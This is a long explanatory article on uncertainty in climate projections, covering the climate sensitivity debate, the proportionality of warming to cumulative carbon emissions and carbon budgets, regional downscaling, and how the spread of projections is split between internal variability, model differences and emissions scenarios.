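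Hannart and colleagues are right about the width of the range. Roe and Baker were right that better knowledge does little to reduce the chance of 4.5 to 8 °C, which matters to anyone planning for bad outcomes, but only while the error stays above about 0.10. Hannart and colleagues estimated that models were already near 0.09, where further progress cuts that chance quickly. Better knowledge always reduces the chance of more than 8 °C, as Roe and Baker noted.

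A second dispute concerned the equation itself, which treats *f* as constant. Zaliapin and Ghil (2010), in *Another look at climate sensitivity*, argued that the extreme response appears only in essentially linear systems. If feedbacks weaken as the planet warms, the tail shrinks. Roe and Baker (2011), in *Comment on "Another look at climate sensitivity" by Zaliapin and Ghil (2010)*, accepted the algebra but disputed the size of the effect. They collected estimates of the nonlinear term from eight modelling studies and found that it would have to be almost ten times larger to reduce the skew much. In several models it had the opposite sign and increased the skew. Zaliapin and Ghil (2011), in *Reply to Roe and Baker's comment on "Another look at climate sensitivity"*, argued that reliable prediction needs both linear and nonlinear methods. The size of the effect matters more here than the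 principle, and Roe and Baker had better evidence on the size, although all of it came from models that might share the same errors.

The climate scientist James Annan called the argument "not really wrong so much as irrelevant". In a blog post titled *Roe and Baker*, Annan (2007) accepted that a bell curve in *f* gives a skewed sensitivity but denied that this explained the lack of progress. He blamed the statistical methods behind the published estimates. Many researchers had started from a uniform prior, which treats every sensitivity in some range as equally likely before they look at any data. If the range runs from 0 to 20 °C, values above 4.5 °C start with a 78% chance. Researchers had also used one kind of evidence at a time, so each estimate was wider than the combined evidence justified.

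The criticism of uniform priors applies more to those studies than to Roe and Baker, whose formula is equivalent to a uniform prior on *f*, which favours low sensitivities. The criticism of using partial evidence applies to both. *The certainty of uncertainty* (2007), a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, cited work by Annan and Julia Hargreaves that combined twentieth-century observations with data from the last ice age. Their combined estimate had a mean near 3 °C, with a high probability that sensitivity is below 4.5 °C. RealClimate still warned against ruling out higher values, because the very warm Eocene climate, about 50 million years ago, is hard to explain without strong feedbacks.

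Annan and RealClimate also disagreed about what kind of uncertainty surrounds climate sensitivity. RealClimate suggested that feedbacks vary, so the true sensitivity is inherently uncertain. Annan replied that sensitivity is a single number that scientists do not yet know. He noted that repeated runs of one model from different starting conditions differ by less than 0.1 °C. If he is right, more evidence should normally narrow the range.

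### Independent evidence and the narrower range

The evidence eventually narrowed the range for climate sensitivity, but slowly. A 1979 report to the US National Research Council led by Jule Charney proposed 1.5 to 4.5 °C without attaching a probability. In 2013 the IPCC gave the same range with a probability of at least 66%. Roe and Baker's forecast for the next report was correct.

Sherwood and colleagues, including Annan, then combined three lines of evidence: the physics of individual feedbacks, which researchers could now study with satellites and detailed cloud simulations; the warming since the nineteenth century; and the record of past climates. All three were hard to reconcile with a sensitivity below 2 °C, and the modest cooling of the last ice age provided the strongest evidence against values above 4.5 °C. Their central calculation gave a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C and a 90% range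 of 2.3 to 4.7 °C.

Combining independent estimates of the same quantity reduces uncertainty, whereas independent errors in successive links of the cascade increase it. If three independent estimates of *f* each have a standard deviation of 0.13, their average has a standard deviation of 0.075, and the range for sensitivity shrinks from 2.5–5.5 °C to 2.8–4.4 °C.

This works only if the estimates are independent. Sherwood and colleagues used climate models to interpret all three lines of evidence, so an error in the models could affect them all. They tested the effects of shared errors, different priors and dropping a line of evidence. Under the tests they considered plausible, the 66% range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5 °C, and the 90% range within 2.0 to 5.7 °C. The IPCC's 2021 assessment, which also combined several lines of evidence, gave a best estimate of 3 °C and a likely range of 2.5 to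 4.0 °C.

Warming since the nineteenth century only loosely limits the upper end of climate sensitivity, because researchers know the warming well but not the forcing that caused it. Sulphur pollution has offset an uncertain share of the greenhouse effect. Suppose the planet has warmed by 1.1 °C and the oceans are absorbing 0.8 watts per square metre. The implied sensitivity is 2.1 °C if the net forcing was 2.7 watts per square metre, 3.4 °C if it was 2.0 and 5.8 °C if it was 1.5. Roe and Armour (2011) found that this uncertainty in past forcing produces the upper tail in estimates from observed warming.

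Recent studies have argued for both higher and lower climate sensitivity. James Hansen, a former NASA climate scientist, and colleagues argued in 2025 for about 4.5 °C, partly because they think pollution has hidden more warming than the IPCC assumes. Their case depends on the weakest part of the historical evidence. Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2024), in *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates*, found that the geographical pattern of ice-age cooling had made earlier estimates too high. Zhou, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity*, used satellite data on how much of the world's cloud consists of ice, which lowered their median from 3.2 to 3.0 °C and their likely range from 2.6–4.0 °C to 2.5–3.7 °C. This refines the assessed range, while Hansen's estimate lies outside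 it.

### What simple climate models do

A full climate model needs a supercomputer, so modelling groups can run only a few scenarios. A simple climate model calculates only global results, using a handful of equations for the carbon sinks, the forcing and the two ocean layers described above. It runs in a fraction of a second.

Modellers calibrate a simple climate model in two stages. They first adjust its parameters to reproduce the global temperatures of each of several complex models in turn. To get probabilities, they then run it with a very large number of parameter combinations and keep, or give more weight to, those that match observed warming, ocean heat and the assessed range of climate sensitivity. The resulting set of combinations gives a range of temperatures for any new emissions path.

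Van Vuuren and colleagues note that simple models calibrated this way let the IPCC estimate temperatures for a large set of scenarios that no complex model had run. But a simple model can't reveal a feedback its equations leave out, and its probabilities depend on the ranges experts chose for the calibration.

### The models that warmed too fast

*A high-resolution database of historical and future climate for Africa* gives an average sensitivity of 3.7 °C, with a range of 1.8 to 5.6 °C, for the models in CMIP6, the round of experiments before CMIP7. Several models were well above the IPCC's likely range, largely because of how they simulated clouds, and some also simulated faster warming in recent decades than was observed. In earlier assessments the IPCC had mostly used the models' average and spread as its projection, but doing so with CMIP6 would have overstated the warming.

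The IPCC instead published what it called assessed warming. Its experts combined model projections adjusted to fit observed warming with results from a simple model calibrated to the assessed sensitivity and transient response. Under SSP5-8.5, this gave 4.4 °C by 2081–2100, with a very likely range of 3.3 to 5.7 °C. Under SSP2-4.5, it gave 2.7 °C, with a very likely range of 2.1 to 3.5 °C.

*Towards annual updating of forced warming to date and constrained climate projections* (2025) describes a test of whether a few unusually warm or cool years could swing projections that are adjusted to observations. Researchers treated simulations as the real world and tried to predict their later warming. Adding each new year of data improved the projections without making them jump about.

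Assessed warming covers only global temperature, but people studying harvests or floods need complete model output. In a 2022 article in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues warned that many such studies still averaged all the models, including the hot ones. The African database illustrates the risk because its 13 models, which also average 3.7 °C, are representative of CMIP6 but warmer than the IPCC's best estimate.

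### Letting the carbon cycle back in

In earlier rounds, every climate model used the same path of carbon dioxide concentrations for a given scenario. This made the models easier to compare, but it left out uncertainty about how much carbon the land and oceans absorb. In the CMIP7 runs that start from emissions, Earth system models, which include the carbon cycle, will calculate the concentrations themselves. Van Vuuren and colleagues expect a wider range of concentrations, which they think will better represent what scientists don't know. Starting from emissions also lets researchers test policies such as planting forests, whose benefits depend on how the land responds.

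The change applies only to carbon dioxide. Methane and other long-lived greenhouse gases will still follow concentrations set in advance in the core runs. Some models have no active carbon cycle and will use a median carbon dioxide concentration path from simple models. Their results will probably spread less than the others, so a range pooled from both kinds of model will partly reflect the mix of models. The designers therefore ask modelling teams that start from emissions to run at least one scenario from concentrations as well, to show how much the carbon cycle adds to the spread.

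A model that calculates its own concentrations can also drift from the measured values before the projection starts. Van Vuuren and colleagues decided against correcting this drift and ask groups to report it as a measure of how well the model works.

A 2014 comparison by Pierre Friedlingstein and colleagues gives some idea of how much wider the range may become. In 11 Earth system models running RCP8.5 from emissions, carbon dioxide in 2100 averaged 985 ppm, with a standard deviation of 97 ppm, compared with 936 ppm in the fixed concentration path. Most of the models already overestimated present-day carbon dioxide, which suggests that some of the excess was model error.

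At 985 ppm, the IPCC's likely range of sensitivity implies eventual warming of 4.5 to 7.3 °C from carbon dioxide alone, or about 1.4 °C either side of the middle. The spread in concentrations alone would change this warming by about 0.4 °C either way. If the errors in concentration and sensitivity are independent, the combined range is only about 4% wider than the range from sensitivity alone. But they are probably correlated, and a correlation of 0.5 would make the range about 17% wider.

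## Warming in proportion to total carbon emitted

Four papers published in 2009 reported that the warming caused by carbon dioxide is nearly proportional to the total amount people have ever emitted and depends very little on when they emitted it. This relationship makes it possible to estimate warming from emissions without calculating the concentration or the forcing in between.

### The 2009 papers

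*Warming caused by cumulative carbon emissions towards the trillionth tonne* (Allen, Frame, Huntingford and colleagues, 2009) used simple climate models that included the carbon cycle, with observations limiting the parameter values. It tested many emissions paths and found that, for a given total, the path barely affected peak warming. Emitting a trillion tonnes of carbon, or about 3,700 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, most probably led to peak warming of 2 °C, with a 90% range of 1.3 to 3.9 °C. People had already emitted about half that amount. For policy, this meant that emitting more slowly would not prevent dangerous warming unless emissions eventually stopped, according to the press release *Save 'trillionth tonne' warn Oxford scientists* (2009).

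In the same issue of *Nature*, Malte Meinshausen and colleagues estimated the chance of exceeding 2 °C for different amounts of carbon dioxide emitted between 2000 and 2050. They found a 25% chance if emissions totaled 1,000 billion tonnes and a 50% chance at 1,440 billion tonnes. Emissions since 2000 already add up to roughly 1,000 billion tonnes.

Damon Matthews, a geographer at Concordia University in Montreal, and his colleagues stated the relationship in its simplest form that June, in *The proportionality of global warming to cumulative carbon emissions*. They built on earlier modelling, which had found that the warming from each tonne does not depend on how much carbon dioxide is already in the air, that the total people can emit for a given temperature does not depend on when they emit it, and that the warming from a single pulse of carbon dioxide stays about constant for decades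 to centuries. Using data from the 1990s, they estimated 1.5 °C of warming per trillion tonnes of carbon, with a 90% range of 1.0 to 2.1 °C. That is about 0.41 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Their estimate is lower than the 2 °C of Allen and colleagues partly because it describes the warming at the time of emission, while Allen's group estimated the eventual peak.

Kirsten Zickfeld, one of Matthews's co-authors, led a paper that estimated how much carbon dioxide could be emitted without exceeding a temperature limit. For a 66% chance of staying below 2 °C, the median estimate was about 2,200 billion tonnes after 2000. For a 90% chance, it was about 620 billion.

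### Why the line is nearly straight

The warming per tonne emitted is a product of three ratios:

$$\frac{\Delta T}{E}=\frac{\Delta C}{E}\times\frac{F}{\Delta C}\times\frac{\Delta T}{F}$$

Here *E* is the total emitted, Δ*C* the part of it still in the air, *F* the forcing and Δ*T* the warming. As the total grows, each ratio changes:

1. The share that stays in the air, Δ*C*/*E*, rises because the land and ocean sinks weaken.
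2. The forcing per tonne in the air, *F*/Δ*C*, falls because forcing is logarithmic.
3. The warming per unit of forcing, Δ*T*/*F*, rises because the deep ocean warms up and draws less heat from the surface.

The table shows the size of these changes if total emissions double and the share in the air rises from 45% to 50%. Its last row gives the response needed to keep warming at 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes.

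| | 2,500 billion tonnes emitted | 5,000 billion tonnes emitted |
|---|---|---|
| Share still in the air | 45% | 50% |
| Concentration | 424 ppm | 601 ppm |
| Forcing (watts per square metre) | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| Forcing per 1,000 billion tonnes emitted | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Warming needed per watt per square metre | 0.51 °C | 0.55 °C |

If the share of emitted carbon that remains in the air had stayed at 45%, the forcing per 1,000 billion tonnes would have dropped to 0.76. The weaker sinks offset about half of the loss. Ocean warming has to offset the rest by raising surface warming per unit of forcing by about 9%. In the two-layer ocean equations with a climate sensitivity of 3 °C, this takes only about 0.4 °C of deep-ocean warming.

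The timing of emissions makes little difference, for a related reason. After a pulse of emissions, the sinks keep absorbing carbon, so the forcing declines. Meanwhile, the deep ocean warms and takes less heat from the surface. The two effects roughly balance, so the surface reaches its new temperature within about a decade and then stays near it. A tonne emitted in 1950 therefore causes about the same warming today as one emitted in 2010, and the total warming is the number of tonnes multiplied by a constant.

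Climate scientists agree on these processes but not on why they balance so closely. One explanation is that the same slow mixing carries both heat and carbon into the deep ocean, so both uptakes decline together. But mixing doesn't explain the logarithmic effect of carbon dioxide, which comes from the way the gas absorbs radiation. In a 2017 paper, the Canadian climate scientist Andrew MacDougall attributed warming's independence from emission timing to two nearly equal ratios: the split of emitted carbon between ocean and air, and the split of trapped heat between ocean and space. He called the match a coincidence unique to carbon dioxide. The two explanations are compatible, since shared mixing can explain why the effects have similar timescales but not why they are the same size. If the match is partly coincidence, researchers can't assume that it holds for emission totals they haven't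 tested.

### From the coefficient to a carbon budget

Researchers call the ratio of warming to total carbon dioxide emitted the transient climate response to cumulative emissions, or TCRE. The IPCC's 2021 best estimate was 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C. To calculate a carbon budget, researchers divide the warming that a temperature limit still allows by the TCRE, which gives the amount of carbon dioxide people can still emit.

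If a further 0.2 °C of warming from carbon dioxide is allowable, the best estimate of TCRE gives a remaining budget of 0.2 ÷ 0.45 × 1,000, or about 440 billion tonnes. The ends of the likely range give about 320 and 740 billion. The TCRE range is symmetric, but the upper end of the budget is about 300 billion tonnes above the central figure and the lower end only about 120 billion below it, because TCRE is in the denominator.

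Three corrections change the result:

- **Other gases and pollutants.** If methane, nitrous oxide and the loss of cooling sulphur pollution use up 0.1 °C of the 0.2 °C, only half is left for carbon dioxide and the budget falls to about 220 billion tonnes.
- **Warming after emissions stop.** The temperature may drift up or down slightly once people stop emitting, and researchers call this drift the zero emissions commitment. The IPCC's 2021 central estimate was zero, with an uncertainty of 0.19 °C either way. That is almost as large as the allowable warming. At one end the budget nearly vanishes, to about 20 billion tonnes, and at the other it is about 870 billion.
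- **Feedbacks missing from the models.** The IPCC allowed about 26 billion tonnes per degree of warming for thawing permafrost and similar effects, with an uncertainty of 97 billion. For 0.2 °C this removes only about 5 billion tonnes, give or take 20.

The usual formula combines them:

$$B=\frac{T_{\text{limit}}-T_{\text{now}}-T_{\text{other}}-T_{\text{after}}}{\text{TCRE}}-E_{\text{feedbacks}}$$

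*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to the 1.5 °C limit. It put human-caused warming in the decade 2016–2025 at 1.24 °C and future warming from other gases and pollutants at 0.10 °C, and assumed that temperature would not change further after emissions stop. This leaves 0.16 °C for carbon dioxide, which allows about 360 billion tonnes of emissions from the middle of the decade. People had emitted 213 billion tonnes of this by the end of 2025, and feedbacks reduce the budget by another 7 billion. These rounded inputs leave about 140 billion tonnes, while the published median is 130 billion.

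The next table gives their remaining budgets from the start of 2026, in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide.

| Chance of staying below the limit | 1.5 °C | 1.7 °C | 2 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 210 | 650 | 1,310 |
| 50% | 130 | 500 | 1,050 |
| 67% | 80 | 390 | 860 |
| 83% | 30 | 300 | 690 |

These probabilities include only the uncertainty in TCRE. When Forster and colleagues also allowed for temperature drift after emissions stop, other gases and missing feedbacks, some budgets for keeping warming below low limits with high probability became negative. A negative budget means people would have to remove carbon dioxide from the air to get back to the limit.

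### Why successive estimates moved

The IPCC's 2014 synthesis report estimated that people could emit 550 billion tonnes of CO2 from 2011 onward and still have a 50% chance of staying below 1.5 °C. Its 2018 special report raised the figure to 580 billion tonnes from 2018 onward, even though people had emitted almost 300 billion tonnes in between. The estimate rose mainly because the 2018 report counted forward from observed temperatures, while the earlier calculation relied on models that had simulated more warming for the emissions to date than had occurred.

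Estimates then fell sharply, from 500 billion tonnes (counted from 2020) in the IPCC's 2021 report to 130 billion in the latest figure from Forster and colleagues. Emissions account for about 250 billion of the 370 billion drop. Another 100 billion or so comes from updated estimates of how much warming sulphur pollution has been hiding, which will emerge as countries clean the air. Newer scenarios took off about 10 billion, and recent high temperatures a few tens of billions.

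The published budget did not change between 2025 and 2026, although people emitted about 42 billion tonnes in 2025. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) attributes this to a reassessment that found a smaller rise in human-caused warming than expected. At the best estimate of TCRE, 42 billion tonnes cause about 0.02 °C of warming, so revising past warming by only that much changes the budget by a year of emissions. The likely range for human-caused warming in 2016–2025 is 1.0 to 1.5 °C. The same calculation would give a budget of roughly 670 billion tonnes if the true figure were 1.0 °C, and zero if it were 1.5 °C.

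The Global Carbon Project, which compiles yearly accounts of carbon sources and sinks, published a slightly different number in November 2026. Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* gives 150 billion tonnes for 1.5 °C, compared with 170 billion in Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026), which lists the previous edition's results. The figure fell by 20 billion in a year when people emitted about 43 billion. In earlier editions the project averaged the IPCC's 2021 estimate with the one from Forster's group, after subtracting the emissions since each was made. The same method now gives about 207 billion from the IPCC estimate and 87 billion from Forster's, which average 147 billion. The higher figure of 150 billion is therefore probably due more to the age of the IPCC estimate than to any new evidence.

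At current emissions, either budget would last between three and four years. Forster and colleagues expect human-caused warming to reach 1.5 °C around 2030, based on its present level and a rate of 0.27 °C per decade. These dates can differ because the budget is reduced to allow for future warming from other gases and pollutants.

### Where the proportionality fails

Methane breaks down in the air within about a decade, so the warming it causes depends much more on current emissions than on the total over time. Steady methane emissions hold the temperature roughly steady, whereas steady carbon dioxide emissions keep raising it. A carbon budget therefore has to assume future emissions of the other gases. Forster and colleagues assume that between 2020 and 2050 methane emissions fall by about 50%, nitrous oxide by about 20% and sulphur dioxide by about 80%. Depending on the actual cuts, the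 budget could be about 200 billion tonnes larger or smaller, which is more than the whole remaining budget for 1.5 °C.

Warming also stops being proportional to total emissions at very high totals. Herrington and Zickfeld (2014), in *Path independence of climate and carbon cycle response over a broad range*, ran 24 emissions paths through a climate model of medium complexity. Warming per tonne was constant up to about 5,500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly twice what people have emitted so far, and declined beyond that. It was also somewhat lower when emissions were faster. This is one model, but a decline is what we would expect from the logarithmic effect of carbon dioxide once the sinks and the ocean can no longer offset it.

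Cooling after an overshoot, a period above the temperature limit, is less well tested than warming. Forster and colleagues treat a tonne removed as cancelling a tonne emitted, an assumption they think is probably valid for small overshoots but less so for large ones. When people take carbon dioxide out of the air, the land and ocean release some of what they had absorbed, so the concentration falls by less than the amount removed. In model experiments by Zickfeld and others (2021), removing carbon dioxide lowered the concentration by less than emitting the same amount raised it.

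According to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), the United Nations Environment Programme now expects warming to peak at 1.7 to 1.8 °C even on its lowest-overshoot path. Returning to 1.5 °C would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide this century, or eight years of emissions. If cooling is proportional to the amount removed, that would lower the temperature by about 0.14 °C, less than the 0.2 to 0.3 °C between the peak and the limit. Part of the gap arises because the peak range is given with a 66% chance and the return with only about 50%. Lower methane emissions could supply some of the remaining cooling, but the task would be harder if removal cooled the planet less than expected.

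### What the shortcut hides

The offsets between sinks, forcing and ocean keep the slope of the line constant as emissions grow. Its steepness can be estimated from two figures in the IPCC's 2021 report. The report put the transient climate response at 1.8 °C, with a likely range of 1.4 to 2.2 °C, and the share of emissions in the air at the time of doubling at 53%, give or take 6 percentage points. Doubling CO2 from 280 ppm means adding about 2,200 billion tonnes of it to the air. If 53% of emissions stay there, people would have to emit about 4,100 billion tonnes. Warming of 1.8 °C for that amount works out to 0.44 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes, close to the published TCRE.

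If the errors in these two numbers are independent, they combine to about 25% either way, or 0.33 to 0.55 °C. The IPCC's range is wider, at 40% either way. The ratio relates directly to emissions and includes the carbon cycle, as Gillett, Matthews and colleagues (2009) say in *Carbon-climate sensitivity*, but its uncertainty is considerable, even though they call it a "well-constrained metric".

With the shortcut, a modeller no longer has to get each link right separately. A model that leaves 60% of emissions in the air and has a transient response of 1.6 °C gives a TCRE of 0.44 °C, and so does one that leaves 50% in the air and has a response of 1.9 °C. They cannot both be right about either link, yet they give the same carbon budget. Someone who multiplies the links has to estimate how their errors are correlated, whereas a measured ratio of warming to emissions already includes any correlation.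 The errors in the separate links matter again when someone needs the concentration itself, for example to project how acidic the ocean will become or how fast crops will grow.

Researchers can also check the coefficient against the historical record, without knowing the climate sensitivity or how fast the ocean takes up heat. Human-caused warming had reached 1.37 °C in 2025, after total emissions of about 2,600 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which gives 0.52 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes. But this warming includes the effects of other gases, which warm the climate, and sulphur pollution, which cools it. If those added a net 0.2 °C, the TCRE is 0.44 °C, and if they cancelled out, it is 0.52 °C. Uncertainty about the effect of sulphur pollution, which makes the upper limit on climate sensitivity less certain, therefore also limits how precisely researchers can estimate the TCRE from the record.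 In AI forecasting as in climate projection, a shortcut like this needs a long record of both the starting quantity and the final outcome, and a reason to expect the effects between them to keep offsetting each other.

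## Regional projections and which source of uncertainty matters when

A carbon budget applies to the whole planet, but a water company needs to know how much rain will fall on one river catchment. Global models can estimate this only coarsely, because they divide the atmosphere into boxes, usually between 50 and 300 km across, and calculate one temperature and one rainfall total for each. A single box can contain a mountain range, the dry valley behind it and a stretch of coast.

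### From a global model to one place

Researchers have two ways of downscaling, or deriving local results from coarse ones. One is to run a regional climate model, which covers only part of the world, in grid boxes perhaps 10 to 25 km wide. It takes the wind, temperature and humidity at its edges from a global model and calculates the weather inside, so it can simulate rain on the windward side of a mountain that the global model has flattened. But it can't correct errors in the data it takes from the global model. If the global model puts storms too far north, the regional model produces detailed rainfall in the wrong places. Its own approximations for clouds and soil also add uncertainty.

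Statistical downscaling estimates local climate from past records instead of simulating the local physics. Researchers use the records to relate large-scale conditions, such as air pressure over an ocean, to measurements at a weather station, then apply that relationship to the future conditions a model projects. The method takes little enough computing to use on hundreds of runs, but it assumes that the relationship will hold in a warmer climate, and a formula fitted to winters with snow on the ground may fail in winters without it.

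Most impact studies also apply bias correction, which adjusts model output to match past observations, and the choice of method can greatly change the results. Suppose a town's summer days average 26 °C with a standard deviation of 4 °C, while a model simulates an average of 24 °C with a standard deviation of 3 °C and then warms by 3 °C. One method adds the missing 2 °C to every day. Another also stretches the model's spread to match the observed one. If daily temperatures follow a bell curve, the first method projects 15 days above 32 °C each summer and the second projects 28. The second method reproduces today's 6 hot days, whereas the first gives only 2. But the stretching also turns 3 °C of warming into 4 °C, and the model's physics doesn't justify the extra degree.

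*Ensembles and uncertainty in climate change impacts* (2014) cites evidence that bias correction can matter as much as the choice of global model. For the number of hot summer days in Europe, it may matter more than the choice of emissions scenario. Few impact studies had examined this source of uncertainty.

### Splitting the spread into three parts

Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, worked out how much of the spread in temperature projections comes from each of three sources:

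- **Internal variability** is natural fluctuation that occurs without any change in outside influences. It can hide or reverse a warming trend for a decade or so.
- **Model uncertainty** arises because different models respond differently to the same forcing.
- **Scenario uncertainty** arises because nobody knows how much people will emit.

Such a division is called a variance partition. Hawkins and Sutton used 15 global models, each run under a high, a medium and a low emissions scenario, and followed these steps:

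1. They fitted a smooth curve, a fourth-order polynomial, to each of the 45 projections from 1950 to 2099. The curve represents the model's response to forcing, and they treated what was left over as internal variability.
2. They calculated the variance of the leftovers for each model and averaged it across models. This gives *V*, which they assumed stays constant over time.
3. For each scenario and year, they calculated the variance between the models' smooth curves. The average over the three scenarios is *M*.
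4. They averaged the models within each scenario and calculated the variance of the three averages, which is *S*.

They assumed that the sources do not interact, so the variances add up without covariance terms. The fractional uncertainty *F* compares the resulting range with the mean warming *G*:

$$T(t)=V+M(t)+S(t),\qquad F(t)=\frac{1.65\,\sqrt{T(t)}}{G(t)}$$

Here *T* is the total variance *t* years ahead, and 1.65 standard deviations either side of the mean cover 90% of a bell curve. If *F* is 0.5 and the mean warming is 2 °C, the 90% range is 1 to 3 °C.

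The table below uses invented figures of a realistic size to show how *F* changes. Temperatures are ten-year averages in °C. Internal variability has a standard deviation of 0.05 °C for the globe and 0.25 °C for a small region.

| Years ahead | Mean warming | Standard deviation between models | Standard deviation between scenarios | *F*, globe | *F*, small region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 1.70 |
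| 40 | 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 65 | 1.7 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 90 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

In the first decade, natural fluctuations are large compared with the warming. Later the warming outgrows them, but the emissions scenarios diverge. Fractional uncertainty, which is the uncertainty divided by the projected warming, is therefore lowest somewhere in between. The low point comes later for a small region because its natural fluctuations are larger.

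### What the partition showed

Hawkins and Sutton found this low point about 40 years ahead for the globe and about 65 years ahead for the British Isles. Internal variability accounted for 40 to 60% of the uncertainty in most regions in the first decade. Scenarios contributed very little in the first 30 years, even for single regions. By the fourth decade, differences between models were the largest source almost everywhere, accounting for more than 70% of the variance at high latitudes. By the ninth decade, scenarios were the largest source over much of the globe, although differences between models still mattered more near the poles, where models simulate feedbacks differently.

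The same calculation on the same generation of models gave quite different results for rainfall. Scenarios contributed little in nearly every region, even at the end of the century. Internal variability was the largest source of uncertainty everywhere in the first decade and in many regions until the third, after which differences between models were the largest. The expected change in rainfall exceeds the uncertainty almost nowhere except near the poles, whereas the expected change in temperature exceeds it in nearly all regions. The tropics have the clearest temperature signal of any region but the weakest rainfall signal.

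Hawkins redrew the pyramid for his 2014 post on Climate Lab Book using global temperatures from CMIP5, the round of model experiments based on the RCPs. The top layer branches into emissions pathways, the middle layer into models, and the bottom layer into repeated runs of the same model. For 2016–2035, the choice of pathway matters far less than the choice of model, but by the end of the century the pathway tends to matter most. Many models had only one run per pathway, so the bottom layer shows too little internal variability.

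A town planning drains for the 2040s therefore gains little from arguing about RCP8.5, but a government weighing what emission cuts would achieve by 2090 has to consider that scenario. The size of the scenario share is partly an artefact of the method, which gives each scenario equal weight, a practice Stephen Schneider warned about. If three scenarios lead to 1.0, 1.8 and 3.7 °C of further warming, and a new round replaces the highest with one that leads to 2.7 °C, the variance between scenarios falls by more than 60%. A partition of uncertainty based on the narrower 2026 scenarios will therefore probably assign a smaller share to human choices and a larger one to models.

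### Correcting the estimate of internal variability

The method's weak point is the smooth curve. Some natural swings last for decades, and a curve fitted to a single run can include such a swing in the estimated response to greenhouse gases. Two models whose runs happen to be in opposite phases of a swing will then appear to respond differently, even if their responses are the same.

Modelling centres can avoid this by running one model many times from slightly different starting conditions. The weather in the runs soon diverges because the atmosphere is chaotic. The average of the runs shows the model's response to forcing, and the spread around it shows the model's internal variability. In *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6* (2020), Lehner, Deser and colleagues collected seven such ensembles, with 16 to 100 runs each. They calculated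 model uncertainty as the variance between the seven averages, and internal variability as the variance between each model's runs.

They also used the ensembles to measure the error in the older method. They treated a single model's runs as if they came from different models and fitted a curve to each. A perfect method would find no model uncertainty. For global temperature, the false model uncertainty peaked at about 10% of the total variance around 2020 and fell below 5% by 2040. For global rainfall it peaked at about 25%. For temperature over the British Isles it reached between 10 and 50%, depending on which model they used. The error matters less when a study includes many models, because the errors partly average out.

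The correction makes a large difference for local rainfall. Averaged over the globe, differences between models accounted for 59% of the variance in the fourth decade under the older method, but only 34% in the large ensembles. Much of what had looked like disagreement between models was chance variation, which better models can't remove.

Results also change from one round of models to the next. The table below shows the shares of variance in local temperature, averaged across the globe, that Lehner and colleagues calculated with the older method. Internal variability accounts for the rest.

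| Decade | Internal variability (CMIP5 / CMIP6) | Models (CMIP5 / CMIP6) | Scenarios (CMIP5 / CMIP6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2024 | 55% / 58% | 14% / 40% | 31% / 2% |
| 2045–2054 | 9% / 9% | 26% / 65% | 65% / 26% |
| 2085–2094 | 2% / 1% | 24% / 45% | 74% / 54% |

Part of the difference arises because some CMIP6 models warm too fast, which widens the spread between models. Another part arises because the CMIP5 scenarios begin to diverge after 2005 and the CMIP6 scenarios after 2014, so the CMIP5 scenarios have had nine more years to separate. A statement such as "scenarios cause most of the uncertainty by mid-century" therefore has to include the model generation and the starting date.

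Internal variability is itself uncertain. Its share of the uncertainty in early-century global temperature varies by almost 50 percentage points depending on which of the seven models is used to estimate it. In the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, it accounts for 40 to 80% of the uncertainty in decadal summer rainfall during the first half of the century. Internal variability can also change with the climate. In part of the Southern Ocean, the loss of sea ice more than halves its contribution by mid-century.

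Metamodel's *What to expect when you're expecting a better climate model* uses these results to assess how much a much finer global model, with boxes 1 km across, could reduce uncertainty. For winter rainfall in Seattle, internal variability accounts for more than 70% of the uncertainty even at the end of the century, so a better model would help little. In the Sahel, where models disagree strongly, it could help a lot. For summer temperatures in southern Europe, differences between models account for about 30% of the uncertainty, which the essay takes as the most that a perfect model could remove. But that 30% is a share of the variance, and the width of the range depends on the square root of the variance, so removing it would narrow the range by only about 16%.

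Forecasters can slightly reduce the uncertainty from internal variability at short range by starting a model from the observed state of the ocean. In one system that Hawkins and Sutton describe, this halved the error variance of global temperature forecasts for the first decade. They assumed the benefit would disappear after 20 years. Deser and colleagues, in *Insights from earth system model initial-condition large ensembles and future prospects*, describe the limits that internal variability sets on regional and decadal projections as irreducible.

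### Why the spread isn't a probability distribution

If 12 of 15 models project a drier summer, it doesn't follow that the chance of a drier summer is 80%, because the models are not a random sample of possible climates and their errors are not independent. Hawkins and Sutton included whichever models had data for all three scenarios. Nobody had chosen those models to cover the plausible range, and few groups had varied the uncertain parameters within their own model. Models that agree on a result may also have left out the same process.

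The models are not independent either. Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *More accurate quantification of model-to-model agreement* notes that models share components and code, which can make projections overconfident. Suppose all 15 models share an error with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C, and each also has its own error of 0.4 °C. The uncertainty of any one model is then 0.5 °C, but the spread among the models is only 0.4 °C, because the shared error moves them all the same way. Averaging the models reduces their separate errors to about 0.1 °C but does not reduce the shared error, so the average's uncertainty is more than three times what someone assuming independence would estimate.

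Hawkins and Sutton said that their estimates were probably lower limits. They also distinguished spread, which is how much predictions differ from each other, from skill, which is how closely predictions match what happens. Weather forecasters can compare the two every day and have found that the relationship is rarely simple, but nobody can yet make that comparison for the climate of 2090.

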